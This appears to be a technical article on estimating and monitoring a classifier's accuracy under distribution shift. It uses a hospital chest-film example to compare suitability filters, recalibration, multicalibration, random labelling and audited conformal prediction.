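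Most statistical tests start from the hypothesis that nothing has changed. This one, a non-inferiority test, starts from the hypothesis that the classifier has become unacceptably worse, and the data have to refute it. With a for the average score, v for the variance of the scores and n for the number of inputs, the test statistic is

t = (a_T + m − a_S) / √( v_S/n_S + v_T/n_T ).

At the usual 5% level and with large samples, the filter returns "suitable" if t exceeds about 1.64 and "inconclusive" otherwise. It never returns "unsuitable", because a good classifier with too few films can produce the same low t as a bad one.

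Suppose there are 1,000 films from each hospital and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. The denominator is then 1.3 percentage points, so a_T + m must exceed a_S by 2.2 points. With a margin of 3 points, the target hospital's average can be up to 0.8 points lower than the source average. With a margin of zero, it has to be 2.2 points higher, and a classifier that does equally well at both hospitals passes only about 5% of the time.

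### What the guarantee assumes

A false positive here is a "suitable" verdict when accuracy has fallen by more than m. The test limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, but only if the average scores match the true accuracies. Let δ_S and δ_T be the amounts by which the average score exceeds accuracy on the source and the target. Pouget and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the test uses the adjusted margin

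m′ = m + δ_S − δ_T.

For example, if the acceptable loss is 3 points and the scores are 1 point too high on the source and 6 points too high on the target, then m′ = −2. The target average would have to be significantly more than 2 points above the source average to pass.

The paper calls this condition δ-calibration, but the guarantee depends only on the two average calibration gaps, not on calibration at each score. Equal gaps cancel, as they do in the difference of confidences. The paper's formal definition of δ has the opposite sign from its margin formula, so combining the two adjusts the margin in the wrong direction.

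Computing δ_T requires target labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest that developers periodically label a small sample of a user's data to measure it, and they acknowledge that there is no guarantee if δ_T is unknown.

### Results on real shifts

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero and no adjustment:

| Target data | Correct decisions | False-positive rate |
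|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 93.3% | 0.2% |

Some of these decisions were easy. Accuracy had fallen in nearly three quarters of the comparisons with later satellite images, so always answering "inconclusive" would have been right that often. On the cell images, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 2% to 50% across target sets, so most differences were obvious.

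In nearly 29,000 comparisons on the satellite data, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. It always returned "suitable" when accuracy had risen by more than 6 points, but it missed many smaller gains. These comparisons reuse 46 target sets and three trained networks, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent tests would.

The good results depend partly on the zero margin, which only requires the average score to move in the right direction. Although the scores often overestimated accuracy on the target, the overestimate grew more slowly than accuracy fell, so the average score still dropped. A larger margin also requires the size of the loss to be right. If the average score falls only half as much as accuracy, a 9-point loss looks like 4.5 points and passes a 5-point margin. When Pouget and colleagues used a 5-point margin,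 miscalibration raised the false-positive rate.

The scores are much less reliable for single images. On source data, the classifier was right about 60% of the time, and the logistic regression correctly predicted whether it was right 77.5% of the time. Many of the regression's mistakes cancelled in the averages.

Using all twelve signals was not clearly better than using one. On the later satellite images, energy alone also gave 91.9% correct decisions, compared with 88.4% for confidence alone. But a poor signal can be dangerous. The standard deviation of the logits, used alone, gave a "suitable" verdict in 81% of the cases where accuracy had fallen.

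### Recalibrating the scores for one target

Białek and colleagues try to remove the calibration gap on the target instead of adjusting a margin for it. Their method, PAPE, assumes covariate shift and a two-class problem:

1. Estimate a weight for each labelled source input with a second classifier, as in importance weighting.
2. Use the weighted source labels to fit a function that converts the original classifier's scores into probabilities of the positive class.
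3. Apply this function to the scores of the target inputs, and add up the results.

In the earlier example with standing and bedside films, all with confidence 0.8, the share of bedside films rises from half at the first hospital to nine tenths at the second. The weights are therefore 1.8 for bedside films (70% accuracy) and 0.2 for standing films (90% accuracy), and the weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 72%. The method replaces the confidence of 0.8 with 0.72, which gives the correct overall accuracy. But every film gets the same value, because the function depends only on the classifier's score.

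The recalibrated probabilities also yield metrics other than accuracy. Suppose the classifier labels 300 films as pneumonia, with a recalibrated pneumonia probability of 0.8, and 700 as healthy, with a pneumonia probability of 0.1. The expected counts are:

| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts pneumonia | 240 | 60 |
| Classifier predicts healthy | 70 | 630 |

The estimated accuracy is 87%, and the estimated sensitivity is 240/310, or 77%. The estimated F1, with pneumonia as the positive class, is 480/610, or 0.79. A hospital that cares mainly about missed pneumonia can directly monitor the expected number of misses, which is 70 here.

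Białek and colleagues prove that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the calibration error of the new probabilities on the target. This guarantee applies to metrics that average a per-input value, but not to F1. It also does not bound the calibration error itself, which depends on how well the weights were estimated.

Their experiments used five tasks from US census data, such as predicting income, in all 50 states. They trained classifiers on 2015 data, fitted the estimators on 2016 data and estimated performance on 2017 and 2018 data in batches of 2,000 people. Over 959 combinations of dataset and classifier, the method estimated accuracy, AUROC and F1 better than every other method tested. The distribution shifts were within one state over a few years, and were probably milder than those caused by moving a classifier to a hospital with different scanners.

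### Scores that add up on many targets

Recalibration has to be repeated for every new target. If the scores are accurate within many subgroups, the hospital can instead prepare for a family of targets in advance.

Let z be 1 if the classifier is right on an input and 0 if it is wrong. A score s(x) is multicalibrated with tolerance α if

| E_S[ c(s(x), x) · (s(x) − z) ] | ≤ α

for every function c in a chosen collection C. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023), in *HappyMap*, give this definition for predictors in general. A function c might equal 1 for bedside films with a score near 0.8 and 0 for all others. If the functions depend only on x and not on the score, the weaker property is called multiaccuracy.

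Multiaccuracy is enough to get the total right. Let w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) be the covariate-shift weight. If the chance of a correct prediction on each input stays the same, then

average score on T − accuracy on T = E_S[ w(x) · (s(x) − z) ].

The right-hand side has the same form as the definition, with w in place of c. So if w belongs to C, the average score is within α of the true accuracy on that target, even if nobody knew w when fitting the scores. Białek and colleagues show that with full multicalibration, the scores also stay calibrated on the target to within α.

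The idea comes from fairness research, which aims to protect groups of people from systematically wrong predictions. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connected it to estimating averages in new populations. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes the resulting property as a small bias on any target within a broad class of unknown shifts. The idea is usually applied to predicting outcomes such as survey responses, but the same argument works when the outcome is whether a classifier is right.

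To train such scores, the algorithm of Deng and colleagues repeatedly looks for a function c that violates the condition and changes the scores slightly to reduce the violation. If the functions lie between −1 and 1 and the step size is α, each step lowers the mean squared error of the scores by at least α². That error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/α² steps, or 400 for a tolerance of 5 points (α = 0.05). Searching a large collection of functions for a violation takes the most computation, and is at least as hard as a standard difficult learning problem.

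The protection stops at the functions in C. Suppose every film has a score of 0.8, the four combinations below are equally common at the first hospital, and the classifier's accuracy is:

| | Standing | Bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 90% | 70% |
| Older patients | 70% | 90% |

The score is exactly right within each of the four groups: standing, bedside, younger and older. At a second hospital, where younger bedside patients and older standing patients each account for 45% of the films, accuracy is 72% but the average score stays at 0.8. Each of the four groups still makes up half of the films, so monitoring their sizes would not detect the shift. Adding the four combinations to C solves the problem, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations.

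When w isn't in C, the total can still be nearly right if some function in C is close to w. The additional error is at most the average absolute difference between the two over the source inputs. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a similar guarantee, which also weakens as the collection's approximation of the true weights gets worse.

The condition is also weak for rare groups, because it limits a group's average score error multiplied by the group's share of the source data. With a tolerance of 1 point, a group that makes up 1% of source films can have any error. If that group makes up 20% of the target, the average score there can be off by 20 points. Including suitably large weights in C prevents this, but the developer then needs enough labelled source films from the group to check the condition for those weights. No collection of subgroups helps with a scanner that is missing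 from the source data, or with a second hospital that labels identical films differently.

### What labels would achieve instead

A simple alternative to all these methods is to label a random sample of target films. If the true accuracy is a, the standard error of the accuracy measured on n labelled films is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a standard error of 4 percentage points, 400 give 2 and 1,600 give 1.

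For a bell-shaped error, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 standard errors, which allows a direct comparison with the estimators in benchmark tables:

| Mean absolute error of a label-free estimator | Random labels that do as well, at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,020 |
| 2 points | 255 |
| 5 points | 41 |
| 10 points | 10 |

In the tests by Rosenfeld and Garg, average thresholded confidence had a mean absolute error of 6.7 points, which a random sample of about 23 labels would match at this accuracy. COTT's error on corrupted ImageNet images was 1.4 points, which would take about 520 labels to match. An estimator can therefore replace hundreds of labels on a shift that suits it, but a hospital can't tell from unlabelled films whether its own shift does. A random labelled sample avoids this problem because its estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the typical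 size of its error is known under any shift.

Labeling a small target sample also compares well with using the error bounds. The logit-based bound of Rosenfeld and Garg guaranteed an accuracy that was, on average, about 15 points below the true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, labels for 102 randomly chosen target examples give a 99% lower confidence limit 15 points below the measured accuracy, without a critic or an assumption about the shift.

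The same comparison applies to the suitability filter, since its guarantee requires labels to measure δ_T. A hospital that has labelled 100 films for this can also use them to measure accuracy directly. Combining the labels with the scores gives a more precise estimate. Suppose that three quarters of the films have a score of 0.95, the rest have a score of 0.35, and both scores are calibrated. The average score is 0.80. The hospital can subtract from it the gap between average score and accuracy on 100 randomly chosen labelled films. The resulting accuracy estimate has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 4.0 from the labels alone. Reaching 3.0 without the scores would take about 173 labels. If the scores are miscalibrated, the labels still correct the average, and the hospital loses only some precision.

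### Choosing by decision

An example of a hidden failure helps compare the uses of the two families. Suppose the second hospital has 2,000 films, 100 of them from a new scanner. The classifier correctly reads only 20% of the new scanner's films and 85% of the others, but it is equally confident on both groups. It makes 365 errors, 80 of them on films from the new scanner, and its overall accuracy is 82% instead of 85%.

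| Decision | Output needed | Unlabelled target inputs | Training for a new site | Effect of the hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one prediction | calibrated probability for that film | one, for scores from the classifier's output | none for confidence | confident errors reach patients |
| Send cases to a human | ranking of the films | the films in the queue | none for confidence, new networks for a self-training ensemble | the errors stay low in the queue |
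| Choose what to label | scores, plus a known chance of selection | the pool of films to choose from | none if scores exist | random labels can still find it |
| Release at a new site | estimated accuracy, or a lower limit on it | hundreds to thousands | none for a confidence threshold, a critic for a bound | the 3-point loss may be acceptable |
| Raise an alarm | change in estimated accuracy | hundreds in each period | usually none after set-up | no alarm if the scores stay the same |

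The hospital should withhold a prediction when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If a wrong reading costs 20 times as much as a review, that happens when the chance of error exceeds 5%. This rule requires accurate probabilities, which even a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee. If the estimated chance of error is 4% and the true chance is 15%, the hospital skips a review it should have done.

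**Sending cases to a human.** A radiologist who can reread 200 films a day needs to know only which 200 to read. Calibration doesn't matter here, so a hospital should choose the method that places the most errors in the top 200. Estimation error is not a substitute for this count, because methods often rank differently on the two tasks. To protect against the hidden failure, the radiologist can spend part of the time on randomly chosen films. Each has a 4% chance of being an error from the new scanner, so the chance of finding at least one such error is about 80% with 40 films and 98% with 100.

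**Choosing what to label.** Labelling the films with the lowest scores is a good way to find errors, but it gives a poor estimate of accuracy. All 150 films flagged by detector B were misclassified, so labelling only those would give an estimated accuracy of zero. The hospital can instead group the films by score, label a random sample from each group, and weight each group's results by its size. This estimate is unbiased even if the scores are wrong. With the scores of 0.95 and 0.35 above, the best division of 100 labels is 58 from the larger group and 42 from the smaller one, which reduces the standard error to 2.8 points.

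Labeling a random sample gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy for a small group. A sample of 100 contains on average five films from the new scanner, and an accuracy estimate based on five films has a standard error of 18 points. A hospital that knows which films come from the new scanner should label more of them. If it labels 50, the standard error falls to about 6 points, which is easily small enough to distinguish an accuracy of 20% from 85%.

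To decide whether to release a model at a new site, the hospital needs to compare overall accuracy with a requirement. The suitability filter is easy to reuse because the developer fits its logistic regression once on source data, whereas density-ratio recalibration needs a new pair of models for each site. But with a 5-point margin, the filter would allow the release of the classifier in the example, which would be correct by the filter's own standard. Pouget and colleagues note that the filter addresses average performance and is not meant for cases where every prediction must be good. Running it separately for each scanner would help only if the scores were lower on the new scanner's films. Each scanner would also need enough films of its own; the smallest satellite dataset in the filter's tests had 666 images.

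Since a release is a single decision with lasting consequences, labelling a few hundred examples is usually a small part of its cost. The unlabelled estimate is then most useful for initial screening, such as deciding which of ten candidate sites to label first.

**Raising an alarm.** Monitoring repeats the same estimate every week, and labelling a new sample each time may be too expensive. A constant overestimate does no harm, because only changes matter. But repeated tests produce more false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, so the hospital needs a stricter threshold or a correction for multiple tests. It shouldn't treat every "inconclusive" result from the suitability filter as an alarm, because there may simply have been too few films. The null hypothesis of an alarm test should be that accuracy has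 not fallen. An alarm can then trigger a round of labelling, which limits the harm if the alarm is false.

### Using a few target labels to audit predictions

Target labels can also improve decisions about single films. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* trains a model like the suitability filter's logistic regression, but on labelled target data. This "audit model" predicts whether the original classifier is right, using features such as the input, its distance from the classifier's training data and the classifier's confidence.

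The method returns a set of possible labels for each input instead of a yes-or-no verdict on the prediction. In a two-class problem, a set that contains both labels amounts to an abstention. The target labels serve two purposes:

1. Half of them train the audit model.
2. The other half determine how implausible a label may be before the method leaves it out. The cutoff is set so that the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

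The second step is conformal prediction. Its 90% guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad, as long as the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the new inputs. But the guarantee is only an average over all inputs, so the sets could contain the true label for every easy film and miss it for the difficult tenth. To avoid this, one version uses the audit model to group the inputs by estimated reliability and adjusts the cutoff for each group.

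The main test used images of lymph-node tissue that may contain tumour. Nine tenths of the target images came from the hospital where the classifier was trained and one tenth from another. The table shows how often the sets contained the true label, for all images and for the least reliable ones, where the classifier was right only about 17% of the time:

| Method | 200 labels: all images | 200 labels: least reliable | Average set size | 1,000 labels: least reliable | Average set size |
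|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 89.3% | 17.9% | 1.03 | 22.2% | 1.04 |
| With audit model | 91.2% | 74.5% | 1.12 | 86.1% | 1.07 |
| Retrained classifier | 89.9% | 85.8% | 1.39 | 89.3% | 1.20 |

All three methods look equally good on average. With 200 labels, the audit model raised coverage of the least reliable images from 17.9% to 74.5%, while adding fewer than one label to the sets for every ten images. Retraining the classifier on the new labels covered more of these images, but only by returning larger sets overall. Its sets were smaller on the least reliable images (1.26 labels) than on average, so their size wouldn't help a pathologist find the difficult cases. The audit model's sets averaged 1.72 labels on those images.

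The results were similar on simulated data with five classes, where one tenth of the target inputs had random labels. With 2,000 target labels, the original classifier's sets contained the true label for 46.5% of these inputs, compared with 92.8% for the audited version and 69.7% for a retrained classifier. The audited sets averaged about 4.5 of the five labels, which is close to the best possible answer when the label is random.

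The method's main limit is the quality of the audit model. Only 100 of the 200 labels train it, and in the tissue test only about ten of those came from the new hospital. The guarantee for unreliable inputs also weakens quickly if the audit model puts inputs in the wrong group. With a target of 90%, a group's guaranteed coverage falls by 1.1 × m/g, where m is the share of all inputs that are misplaced and g is the group's share of all inputs. If the unreliable group makes up 5% of inputs and the audit model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the group's guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 46%.
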